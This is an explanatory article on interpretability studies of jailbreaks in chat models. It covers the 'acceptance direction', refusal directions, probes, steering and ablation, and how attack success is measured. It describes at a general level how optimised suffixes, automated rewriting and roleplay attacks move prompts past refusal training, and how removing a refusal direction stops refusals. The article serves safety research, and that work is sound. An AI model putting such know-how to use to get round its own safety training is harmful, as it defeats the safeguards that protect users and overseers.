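# The acceptance direction in language models and how successful jailbreaks move prompts toward compliance

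## Prompts, refusals and jailbreaks inside a chat model

A chat model computes vectors from its input, and the acceptance direction points from the region where the vectors for harmful requests tend to fall to the region where those for harmless requests do. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) named this direction and used it to explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. According to the paper, a jailbreak succeeds by moving the vector for a harmful request in this direction.

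### From a request to a vector

When a user asks a chat assistant how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a representation, or hidden state.

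Each layer updates every token's vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after layer 10 is the starting vector plus everything the first ten layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer takes hundreds of runs.

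A chat template usually places the developer's general instructions before the user's message and a few fixed tokens after it, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call these fixed tokens post-instruction tokens. Although the tokens are identical for every prompt, their representations depend on the prompt because attention lets each position draw on all earlier positions, but no later ones. The last template token can therefore take in the whole request, and the model computes the first token of the answer from that token's vector.

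Most studies measure at the tokens that follow the user's request. Lin and colleagues used the final hidden state of the last input token. Arditi and colleagues tried every layer and every post-instruction position and kept the combination that best controlled refusal. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) provide some independent support for looking in this region. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, they searched for the smallest internal edits that make a jailbroken model refuse again. In later layers, the effective edits were almost entirely on punctuation and post-instruction tokens, but in earlier layers the tokens of the request itself mattered most.

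### Directions and projections

Real representations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. In a hypothetical model, two harmful requests are at (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two harmless ones are at (3, 5) and (5, 5). The harmful average is (1, 1) and the harmless average is (4, 5). Subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one gives the difference in means, (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a length of 1.

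The projection of a vector measures how far it reaches along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The harmful average has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the harmless average has a projection of 6.4. If rewording moves a harmful request from the harmful average to (3, 2), its projection rises to 3.4, so it has covered two of the five units between the averages. Saying that jailbreaks move prompts "towards" the harmless side means that they raise this projection.

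Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Researchers use it to check whether two methods have found the same direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The method dates from the early twentieth century, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Elman was applying it to the hidden states of a small language network in 1991. For the four points above, the first component is roughly (0.66, 0.75), which is close to the difference in means and accounts for 92%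 of the variance.

That agreement depends on the points chosen for the example. If the same points are spread out sideways, with the harmful ones at (−9, 1) and (11, 1) and the harmless ones at (−6, 5) and (14, 5), the averages and the difference in means stay the same. But the first component becomes almost horizontal, at about (1.00, 0.03), and tracks whatever made the prompts vary sideways, perhaps their length. For this reason, Lin and colleagues, who worked in a two-dimensional PCA space, used harmful and harmless prompts of similar format and length. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the first two components explained 46% and 4% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of that model's representations leaves out about half of the variation among the prompts.

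All of this assumes that a direction can represent a concept. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and find good support for a weak version, which holds that some concepts are represented this way. There are also well-documented counterexamples. They caution that even where a refusal direction works, it may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### Refusal training and the ways around it

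A model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse requests, so developers train it further to do so. They may fine-tune it on example answers, reward it according to human judgements (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or train it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *Refuse without Refusal (2026)* divides the typical safety-training answer into a refusal statement and a rationale, and finds that the stock statement contributes substantially to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Stock openings also mattered in older models. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep (2024)*, safety training had changed the models of the time mostly in the first few tokens of their answers, which is a good reason to examine the vector that produces the first token.

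The studies of jailbreak representations use four main kinds of attack:

- An optimised suffix is a string, often unreadable, that a search program appends to the request to make an agreeing answer more likely. The best-known method is GCG.
- Automatic rewriting uses a program, sometimes a second language model, to revise the wording of the prompt repeatedly. PAIR and AutoDAN are the usual examples.
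- Roleplay sets the request inside a fiction or gives the model a persona.
- A forced opening supplies the first words of the answer, so that the model continues from an agreeing start.

Other attacks use translation, encoding or several turns of conversation. Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one explanation fits them all, because different attacks may strengthen or suppress different internal concepts.

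### Reading representations and editing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property such as harmfulness from a model's representations. An accurate probe shows that the representations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses the features read by a truth probe. They broke the probe's direction into smaller features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

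Refusal probes show the same gap between accuracy and causal effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models (2026)*, refitting a refusal probe on a differently scaled version of the representations left its accuracy unchanged but halved its causal effect. A probe may also detect something other than what its label suggests. On one independent prompt set, the harmful-request probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation (2026)* flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Like probes, PCA plots and projections measure representations without changing them, so two neatly separated clusters show only a correlation.

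To show that a direction affects what a model does, researchers have to change a representation and watch the output. Steering changes the representations while the model runs by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction. Ablation removes the part of a representation that lies along the direction. In the two-number example, the vector (3, 2) has a projection of 3.4 on (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose projection is zero. If a model stops refusing after such an edit, the direction had some influence on refusal.

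Further conclusions from steering are less clear. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Steering too strongly produces nonsense. A null result is also weak evidence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Activation patching replaces representations from one run of a model with those recorded in another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its representations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one representation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the two prompts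 affects the answer. For jailbreaks, the natural pair is a request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version of the same request.

Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether that part is necessary. If refusal required two internal signals together, copying one of them into a run that lacked both would not restore refusal, but removing either from an intact run would stop it. A researcher who tried only the first experiment would wrongly dismiss both signals.

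### Counting successful attacks

Comparing successful and failed jailbreaks requires a way to tell them apart. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful, on-topic answer. Many studies have estimated it by searching answers for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models (2026)* searches for 30 such phrases and counts almost any answer without them as a success. This method is free and instantaneous, which matters with some 215,000 answers to label. But it misses refusals that are worded unusually, and it counts an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

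Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models. Compared with their ratings, phrase matching overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank attacks as more effective when people ranked them as less effective (a rank correlation of −0.39). This was partly because jailbreaks often made the models less capable, so they stopped refusing but gave vague or useless answers.

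Arditi and colleagues dealt with this by reporting two scores, one for refusal phrases and one from a separate model that detects harmful content. Most recent work uses a model as the judge, and the choice of judge still affects the measured success rate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set of answers and 95% of another. On the second set, which contained no outright refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge were failures according to the human labels. Judges often overcount successes in this way. When *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked its main judge against two human raters on 97 answers, all five errors were failures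 counted as successes. Success rates are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different judges.

Phrase matching can produce false evidence that successful jailbreaks move prompts along the acceptance direction. Extra text can change a prompt's meaning so much that the model answers a different, harmless question, for instance by telling a joke. Phrase matching would count this as a successful jailbreak, and the prompt's representation may well lie near those of harmless prompts because the prompt no longer asks for anything harmful. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by adding a classifier that treats off-topic answers as failures.

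### What the clusters might mean

Even with sound labels, a shift towards the harmless cluster may mean either that the jailbreak makes a harmful prompt look acceptable to the model, or that the model still represents the prompt as harmful and answers anyway. *JailbreakLens (2024)*, which examined seven attacks on Llama and Vicuna models, supports the first interpretation, that the model answers because the jailbreak makes the harmful prompt resemble a safe one. But in these comparisons the model usually refuses the harmful prompts and accepts the harmless ones. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues ask whether the clusters reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

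## How the acceptance direction is computed

Lin and colleagues calculated the acceptance direction from 200 anchor prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but it is harder to choose the prompts and work out what the resulting direction represents.

### From anchor prompts to a unit vector

The model first reads each anchor prompt. For a prompt x, let h(x) be the vector that the last layer produces for the last token of the input. On Llama-2-7b-chat, h(x) contains 4,096 numbers. PCA then reduces each vector to two coordinates:

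g(v) = Vᵀ(v − a)

Here v is any representation, and a is the average of the anchor prompts' representations. V is a matrix whose two columns are the first two principal components, and Vᵀ is the same matrix with its columns turned into rows. Multiplying v − a by Vᵀ gives its projection on each component. Lin and colleagues fitted the PCA to the anchor prompts alone and then placed all other prompts in the same plane.

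The next step is to average the coordinates of each set. The acceptance centre, cₐ, is the average of g(h(x)) over the 100 harmless anchors, and the refusal centre, cᵣ, is the average over the 100 harmful ones. The acceptance direction, eₐ, is the unit vector that points from the refusal centre to the acceptance centre:

eₐ = (cₐ − cᵣ) / ‖cₐ − cᵣ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. To measure how far a request x₀ moves when an attacker rewrites it as x, Lin and colleagues project the change in its coordinates on this direction:

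s(x) = [g(h(x)) − g(h(x₀))] · eₐ

The dot stands for taking the projection. A positive score is a move towards the harmless side.

Suppose the refusal centre is at (0, 0) and the acceptance centre is at (8, 6). Dividing the difference, (8, 6), by its length, 10, gives the acceptance direction, (0.8, 0.6). If rewording moves a harmful request from (1, −1) to (5, 3), the change is (4, 4) and the score is 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.6. The request has therefore moved 5.6 units in the acceptance direction, compared with the 10 units between the centres.

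A different rewording might move the request by (−3, 4). The representation has moved 5 units, but the score is −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 0, because the move is at right angles to the acceptance direction. A Llama-2-7b vector can move in 4,096 independent directions, counting the acceptance direction, and the other 4,095 are at right angles to it and leave the score unchanged.

The score also has no upper limit. A move of (80, 60) scores 100, but it takes the prompt far beyond the harmless anchors, where neither set has any prompts. A high score is therefore evidence that the prompt moved in the acceptance direction, but a researcher has to check separately whether it ended up among the harmless prompts.

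Researchers have to compute the acceptance direction separately for each model, because the axes of one model's vectors have no fixed relation to the axes of another's. Lin and colleagues conjecture that models also represent harmfulness differently because their architecture, data and training differ.

### Why the anchors are matched

Because PCA picks up whatever varies most, Lin and colleagues needed anchor sets that differed in harmfulness and little else. They used sets that Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) had built to study safety prompts in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. Zheng and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to pick a verb and write two "How to" questions with it, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmless question is about disposing of recyclable materials and the harmful one is about disposing of evidence after a crime. They discarded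 every pair whose harmless question gpt-3.5-turbo refused to answer, and inspected the rest by hand. One "harmless" question they removed was about smuggling important documents past a security checkpoint. Finally, they sampled pairs of similar length. The harmful questions average 14.0 tokens and the harmless ones 13.8.

When the harmful and harmless prompts are not matched, a classifier can separate them accurately without detecting harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish standard lists of harmful requests from general-purpose instructions, which differ in phrasing as well as in harmfulness. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on the same task.

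Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping the request's grammar and length. For one probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, accuracy fell from 99.0% on the original requests to 24.4% on the harmless rewrites, about three-quarters of which the probe flagged as harmful. Accuracy rose to 82.7% when GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original form. The probe had mostly learned how harmful requests in its training data were worded.

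Wang and colleagues count Lin and Zheng among the researchers who reported a clear separation between harmful and harmless prompts. But Wang and colleagues did not match their own training sets, so their results are a good argument for matching but weaker evidence against separation on matched anchors. Matching probably doesn't remove the whole problem, because the questions in a pair share a verb and a format but only one mentions a crime. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process, and a direction computed from matched pairs could respond to vocabulary in the same way.

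Zheng and colleagues tested how much it matters to match harmful and harmless prompts in their method, which tunes a safety prompt so that harmful requests move towards refusal and harmless ones move away from it. They replaced the harmful questions with commands from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, and kept the harmless questions. Averaged over eight models, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests stayed at 1.6%, but the win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. Zheng and colleagues think the drop was probably due to the difference in format between commands and questions. They also trained on the replacement prompts, so the change in the prompts used to compute the direction may not explain the whole drop.

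More recent work matches prompts even more closely. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. Each group has one request that the model should refuse as unsafe, one that it should refuse because it cannot know the answer, and a control for each, minimally edited so that the model should answer it. Son and colleagues also tested whether shared templates explained why the two kinds of refused prompt had similar representations. If so, the controls, which share the templates, should have been at least as similar to each other as the refused prompts were. The controls were more similar at every layer of all six models, so the templates alone could not explain the directions that they went on to compare.

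Jailbreak prompts differ from the anchors even when the anchors are closely matched to each other. Lin and colleagues attacked AdvBench commands, and many attacks add a long stretch of text to the command. Matching the anchors by length keeps length from creating a gap between their two centres, but a longer prompt may still project differently onto the direction for reasons unrelated to harm. Testing for this would require harmless prompts with similar additions.

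### How well the two sets separate

On Llama-2-7b, the two components explain roughly 50% of the variance, and 85.57% of that explained variance lies between the sets. This part comes from the distance between the sets' centres, and the rest comes from the scatter of prompts around each centre. In the toy example, where the centres are 10 units apart, a share of 85.57% would mean that prompts typically lie about 2 units from their own centre, so the clusters would barely overlap.

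For Gemma-7b, Lin and colleagues report that only 7.96% of the variance lies between the sets. This is a share of the variance in the whole representation space, whereas the 85.57% for Llama-2-7b is a share of the variance in the two-dimensional plane. The plane contains 50.43% of Llama's total variance, so the part that lies between the sets is 0.8557 × 50.43%, or about 43% of the total. Any remaining difference between the centres lies along a single direction outside the plane. This adds at most 4 percentage points, because no such direction carries more variance than the second component's 4%. The comparable figure for Llama-2-7b is therefore between 43% and 47%, against 8% for Gemma-7b. That difference is still large, but it is about half the difference between the published figures.

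Lin and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma-7b cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones is doubtful, as is their explanation that its developers did not explicitly align it. Google released versions of the model fine-tuned for safety as well as helpfulness, according to its technical report, *Gemma* (2024). Arditi and colleagues list the same chat model, Gemma 7B IT, among those aligned by preference optimisation, and they found a direction in it that controls refusal.

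A low share of variance is also compatible with good separation, because representations have thousands of dimensions and two clusters can be cleanly separated along one of them while the prompts scatter widely along the others. The 8% figure shows that harmfulness is not a dominant source of variation in Gemma-7b's last layer, which is a good reason to doubt that a plane chosen for its variance will capture harmfulness in that model. But it is only weak evidence about whether the model's representations separate the two sets.

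The distance between the centres is also a poor guide to how safely a model responds. Lin and colleagues measured a distance of about 90 units on Llama-2-7b, 79 on Gemma-7b and 34 on Vicuna-7b, a chat model with much lighter safety training. Yet when Zheng and colleagues ran the harmful anchors through Vicuna, 97% of its answers were safe. Distances are meaningful only relative to the scatter within the same model, so comparisons between models should use the fraction of the gap that a prompt has covered.

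Later work has found the same basic pattern. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) also plotted last-token, last-layer vectors on two principal components and found a relatively clear separation in ordinary chat models. However, the choice of layer affects the result. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fitted a separate harm direction at each layer and measured its cosine similarity with the last token's vector. In a Llama-3.1-8B model that had received further safety training, the values for harmful prompts were close to zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the late ones. Harmless prompts showed no such rise.

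The choice of token is more complicated for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses two vectors, one recorded just before the reasoning begins and the other just before the answer. The first position corresponds to Lin and colleagues' "last token of the input", but by the time the model starts its answer, its input also includes its own reasoning.

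### Comparison with a plain difference in means

Arditi and colleagues left out the PCA. They averaged the full vectors for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, so their refusal direction points the opposite way from the acceptance direction. The two constructions are closely related. Let μₐ and μᵣ be the averages of the full vectors for the harmless and harmful anchors. Because the PCA subtracts the same vector a from both, a cancels out:

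cₐ − cᵣ = Vᵀ(μₐ − μᵣ)

The acceptance direction is therefore the difference in means with everything outside the PCA plane removed. The two methods give the same line only if the plane contains the whole difference. Suppose the centres in the toy example also differ by 10 units along a third axis, which PCA has dropped because the prompts vary more along the first two. The full difference is then (8, 6, 10), and its cosine similarity with the acceptance direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0), is only 0.71.

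For Llama-2-7b, the plane holds at least 43 of the 47 percentage points of variance that could lie between the sets, so the cosine similarity between the acceptance direction and the full difference in means must be at least 0.95. On that model, the PCA makes the plots possible but hardly changes the direction. Lin and colleagues do not give the figures needed for the same calculation on Gemma-7b, where the two directions could be much further apart.

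A theoretical argument also supports using the plain difference in means. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, considered pairs of representations, one with a desired behaviour and one without, and asked which single vector, added to the second, best approximates the first. If D is the first representation minus the second and v is the added vector, the average squared error is the average of ‖D − v‖². This equals the variance of D plus the squared distance from v to the mean of D. The variance does not depend on v, so the error is smallest when v is the mean of D.

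Im and Li then compared several methods on Llama-7B-Chat. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with the mean difference produced the target answer 90% of the time, compared with 66% for the first principal component of the representations. On another behaviour, corrigibility, the PCA-based directions failed to separate the positive and negative examples in their plots. Lin and colleagues' method uses PCA to choose a plane and then takes the difference in means within it, so it has this problem only to the extent that the difference lies outside the plane.

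Neither method accounts for how the prompts scatter around their centres. Fisher discriminant analysis does. It finds a direction along which the classes are far apart and each class is tightly packed, as the tutorial *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) explains. This direction may classify prompts better when the scatter is uneven, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

The two groups also guarded against irrelevant differences between prompts in different ways. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from AdvBench and three similar collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction set. Because these prompts were not matched, the difference in means also includes differences in phrasing and topic. To compensate, they tested how each candidate direction changed the model's behaviour and kept one that switched refusal on and off with little other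 effect. Lin and colleagues matched their prompts and used the resulting direction. Matching makes it easier to say what the direction represents, but Arditi and colleagues' test gives better evidence that it affects the model's behaviour.

### Harmful prompts that are also refused prompts

Zheng and colleagues originally collected the anchors to find out why safety prompts work. A safety prompt is placed before the user's request and tells the model to avoid harmful answers. It might help the model recognise harmful requests, or it might just make the model more likely to refuse. They ran the anchors through eight open chat models of about 7 billion parameters each, first without a safety prompt and then with each of three safety prompts, and sampled 20 answers per question.

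The harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. The safety prompts moved both sets in similar directions, generally towards the region where the models refused more often. With the longest of the three prompts, the share of harmful questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 answered at least once in 20 attempts fell from 65% to 20%, but the share of harmless questions that Llama-2-7b-chat refused at least once rose from 4% to 21%. The text around a request can therefore make refusal more likely without making harmful requests easier to distinguish.

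Zheng and colleagues drew two boundaries in the reduced space to analyse these shifts. They fitted one to the labels "harmful" and "harmless", and the other to how often the model had refused each question. They took their refusal direction from the second boundary. Lin and colleagues used only the harmfulness labels, although they named the two centres after acceptance and refusal.

For Llama-2-7b-chat, the line between the two centres would be almost identical whether a researcher labelled the anchors by harmfulness or by refusal. Without a safety prompt, the model refused in all 2,000 of its answers to the harmful anchors and in only 54 of its 2,000 answers to the harmless ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from the anchor data whether the acceptance direction represents harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 is more informative because it complied in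 1,047 of its 2,000 answers to the harmful anchors, so a direction based on harmfulness could be quite different from one based on refusal.

Selecting prompts carefully makes harmfulness and refusal overlap even more. Zheng and colleagues dropped the harmless questions that gpt-3.5-turbo refused, which removed some of the cases in which the two labels might have differed. Son and colleagues were stricter, keeping a group of prompts only if all six of their models refused the two requests meant for refusal and answered both controls. These filters produce clean clusters, but they leave no prompts for which harmfulness and refusal differ.

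One way to separate harmfulness from refusal is by token position. *HARC* (2026), a study of safety training, uses the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from the post-instruction tokens. This follows Zhao and colleagues, who separated harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

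## Where successful and failed jailbreak prompts land

If jailbreaks work by moving prompts in the acceptance direction, successful ones should end up closer to the harmless anchors than failed ones. Lin and colleagues tested this by attacking the first 100 harmful commands in AdvBench with GCG, which adds an optimised suffix, and with AutoDAN and PAIR, which rewrite the prompt. They targeted the chat versions of Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-13b, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7b, and covered Vicuna-7b in an appendix.

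Lin and colleagues computed the centres of the original, failed and successful prompts, counting off-topic answers as failures. They then measured how far each centre lay from the two anchor centres along the acceptance direction.

### Distances as shares of the gap

On Llama-2-7b, the harmful and harmless centres are 90.5 units apart. The original commands lie 5.5 units from the harmful centre, or 6% of the way to the harmless one. Commands with a failed GCG suffix are 20% of the way, and those with a successful suffix are 50% of the way.

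The table shows the results of the same calculation for every model and method. Failed prompts come before the arrow and successful ones after it, with the number of successes in 100 attempts in brackets. A negative share means the prompts lie beyond the harmful centre, on the side away from the harmless one.

| Model | Original commands | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 6% | 20% → 50% (40) | 17% → 49% (11) | 59% → 68% (6) |
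| Llama-2-13b | 1% | 17% → 53% (18) | 35% → 51% (5) | 55% → 59% (6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 45% → 48% (60) | 41% → 53% (1) | 61% → 64% (12) |
| Gemma-7b | 10% | 49% → 52% (60) | 23% → 45% (54) | 57% → 55% (36) |
| Vicuna-7b | 58% | −14% → 8% (99) | no failures → 47% (100) | 54% → 50% (54) |

All nine comparisons on the Llama models match the hypothesis. The clearest are for GCG on the two Llama-2 models, with gaps of 30 and 36 percentage points. On Llama-3-8B the GCG gap is only 3 points. A shortage of successful attacks doesn't explain this, since 60 succeeded and 40 failed.

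Several other gaps are based on very few prompts. AutoDAN succeeded once on Llama-3-8B, so the 53% is the position of a single prompt. PAIR succeeded six times on Llama-2-7b, where its failures and successes are about 9 units apart. Based on that model's variance figures, the anchor prompts scatter around their own centres by up to 19 units along the direction. If PAIR prompts scatter as widely, an average of six has a standard error of up to 19/√6, or about 8 units, nearly as large as the gap.

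The number of successes also depends on the set-up. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak research, reports that PAIR succeeded in 37% of attempts on Llama-3-8B, compared with 12% here, using different requests and a different judge. Some prompts in the "failed" group might therefore have counted as successes in a different set-up.

### No common threshold

Moving far along the acceptance direction is not enough for a prompt to succeed. In the table, failed PAIR prompts on Llama-2-7b average 59%, farther along than the successful prompts from GCG or AutoDAN. The same is true of all five models.

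On the Llama models, jailbreak prompts that succeed tend to be farther along the acceptance direction than those that fail, when both are made with the same method for the same model. However, the method that moves prompts farthest isn't the most successful one. Averaged over all 100 attempts on Llama-2-7b, PAIR prompts are at 59% and GCG prompts at 32%, but PAIR succeeded 6 times and GCG 40 times.

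One possible reason failed PAIR prompts move so far is that some have gone off-topic. Those prompts no longer ask for anything harmful, so they would lie near the harmless anchors. Lin and colleagues do not report how many failures were off-topic.

A rewritten prompt may also look harmless to the model and still trigger a refusal. In *HARC*, for example, PAIR prompts had a negative projection on the harmfulness direction but still activated the refusal direction. DAN, a well-known roleplay prompt, lowered refusal and left harmfulness intact. An axis that mixes harmfulness and refusal could give a PAIR prompt a high score because it looks harmless, even though the model is about to refuse it.

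### Vicuna and the stopping rule

The order reverses for PAIR on Gemma-7b, where failed prompts are at 57% and successful ones at 55%. Lin and colleagues call this an exception and attribute it to the model's poor separation of the anchors.

The Vicuna results fit the hypothesis less well. The original commands are already at 58%, yet Vicuna complied with only 4% of the full AdvBench list without an attack. All three attacks moved prompts away from acceptance on average. Successful PAIR prompts are at 50%, successful AutoDAN prompts at 47% and successful GCG prompts at 8%, although GCG succeeded 99 times out of 100. Format may explain part of the starting position, since AdvBench consists of commands and the anchors are "How to" questions, but it doesn't explain why the successful attacks moved prompts away from acceptance.

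The gap between successful and failed prompts also depends on when the search stops. In the main runs, GCG and AutoDAN stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, so successful prompts were recorded at that point and failed ones only after the full search. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping to compare all the prompts at the same stage. For GCG on Llama-2-7b, failed prompts were at 24% and successful ones at 39%, a gap half as large as before. The gap shrank from 36 points to 10 on Llama-2-13b and grew slightly, from 3 points to 5, on Llama-3-8B.

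The other results without early stopping add little support. AutoDAN had no successes on any Llama model, so its successes and failures could not be compared there. For GCG, the order reversed on Gemma-7b, where failures were at 51% and successes at 50%, and on Vicuna, where failures were at 9% and successes at 3%. Lin and colleagues write that their conclusion still holds. That is fair for GCG on the Llama models, but those are the only new comparisons on models for which they claim good separation.

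### Cause or trace of the decision

Even a large and reliable gap could result from the model's decision rather than cause it. The measurements use the last-layer vector that produces the first token of the answer, and refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases. The vectors for prompts the model is about to refuse should therefore differ from those for prompts it is about to answer, whatever caused the decision.

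Xu and colleagues compared successful and failed prompts from 13 attacks layer by layer. The cosine similarity between the two groups fluctuated in the early layers and then dropped sharply at the last one, which fits the suspicion that the last layer exaggerates the difference. The projections still have some value, because the two groups could have separated along some other direction, but the drop is a good reason to look at earlier layers as well.

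*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) used one dataset to compute a direction from refused to jailbroken inputs at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, and then applied it to several kinds of input. It divided the shift along this direction by the total length of the change in the representation, so an input could not score highly just by changing the representation a lot. Jailbroken inputs shifted farther than refused inputs in all three harmful settings, and harmless inputs stayed near zero. The pattern therefore isn't confined to the last layer or to text, although the paper fitted this direction to jailbreak outcomes rather than to plain harmful and harmless prompts.

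### A closed region instead of a line

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* that harmful prompts occupy a closed region and that a jailbreak works by moving a prompt out of it in any direction, not only towards the harmless prompts.

The researchers recorded the last input token's vector at every layer of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 for 32,507 prompts. Of these, 20,000 were harmless, 8,556 were harmful and 3,951 came from seven jailbreak methods. They plotted these vectors using multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in two dimensions so that the distances between them stay as close as possible to the original ones.

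Gao and colleagues attribute disagreements among earlier studies to small samples. They first repeated an analysis from *JailbreakLens* with 100 prompts of each type. A straight line separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and most jailbreak prompts fell on the harmless side. When they used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, about half of the jailbreak prompts fell with the harmful ones. Small samples may also be a problem for the acceptance direction, which is based on 100 anchors of each kind.

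In the full sample, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in most layers, and jailbreak prompts formed separate groups outside the harmful region. Gao and colleagues conclude that no straight boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts. But overlap in a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that no such boundary exists in the original 4,096 dimensions.

Gao and colleagues also drew a ball around the centre of the harmful prompts at each layer, just large enough to hold 80% of them. Less than 40% of the jailbreak prompts fell inside it. But many of these jailbreak prompts seem to have failed. The paper describes them as having induced harmful outputs, yet in its own test without a defence, Vicuna refused 82% of AdvPrompter prompts, 87.5% of prompts with a universal GCG suffix and 60% of COLD-Suffix prompts.

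These percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts in the main sample (for example, 82.05% of the 1,872 AdvPrompter prompts is 1,536), so the two sets of prompts appear to be the same. Across the six methods with published refusal rates, the model refused about 59% of the prompts. The plots and the ball show only where attacked prompts go, not where the successful ones go, and some of the shift may come from adding text to a request.

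In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues tested the boundary by shifting the model's vectors for harmful prompts a set distance in a random direction and counting how often the answer still contained a refusal phrase. With no shift, more than 99% of answers did. The rate fell as the distance grew, mostly within a narrow range, which was about 10 to 20 units at the first layer and farther out in deeper layers. They used the steepest part of the fall to estimate where the boundary lies.

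If random shifts really made the model comply, this would be a serious problem for the acceptance-direction account. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given one, so a shift of 20 units typically moves a vector only about 0.3 units (20/√4096) along the acceptance direction. But large random shifts also damage the model, and counting refusal phrases scores a garbled answer as a success. Some of the published examples do comply, while others are odd, such as a reply that begins mid-sentence and still declines. It is unclear how much of the drop in refusals is compliance without a judge that reads the answers.

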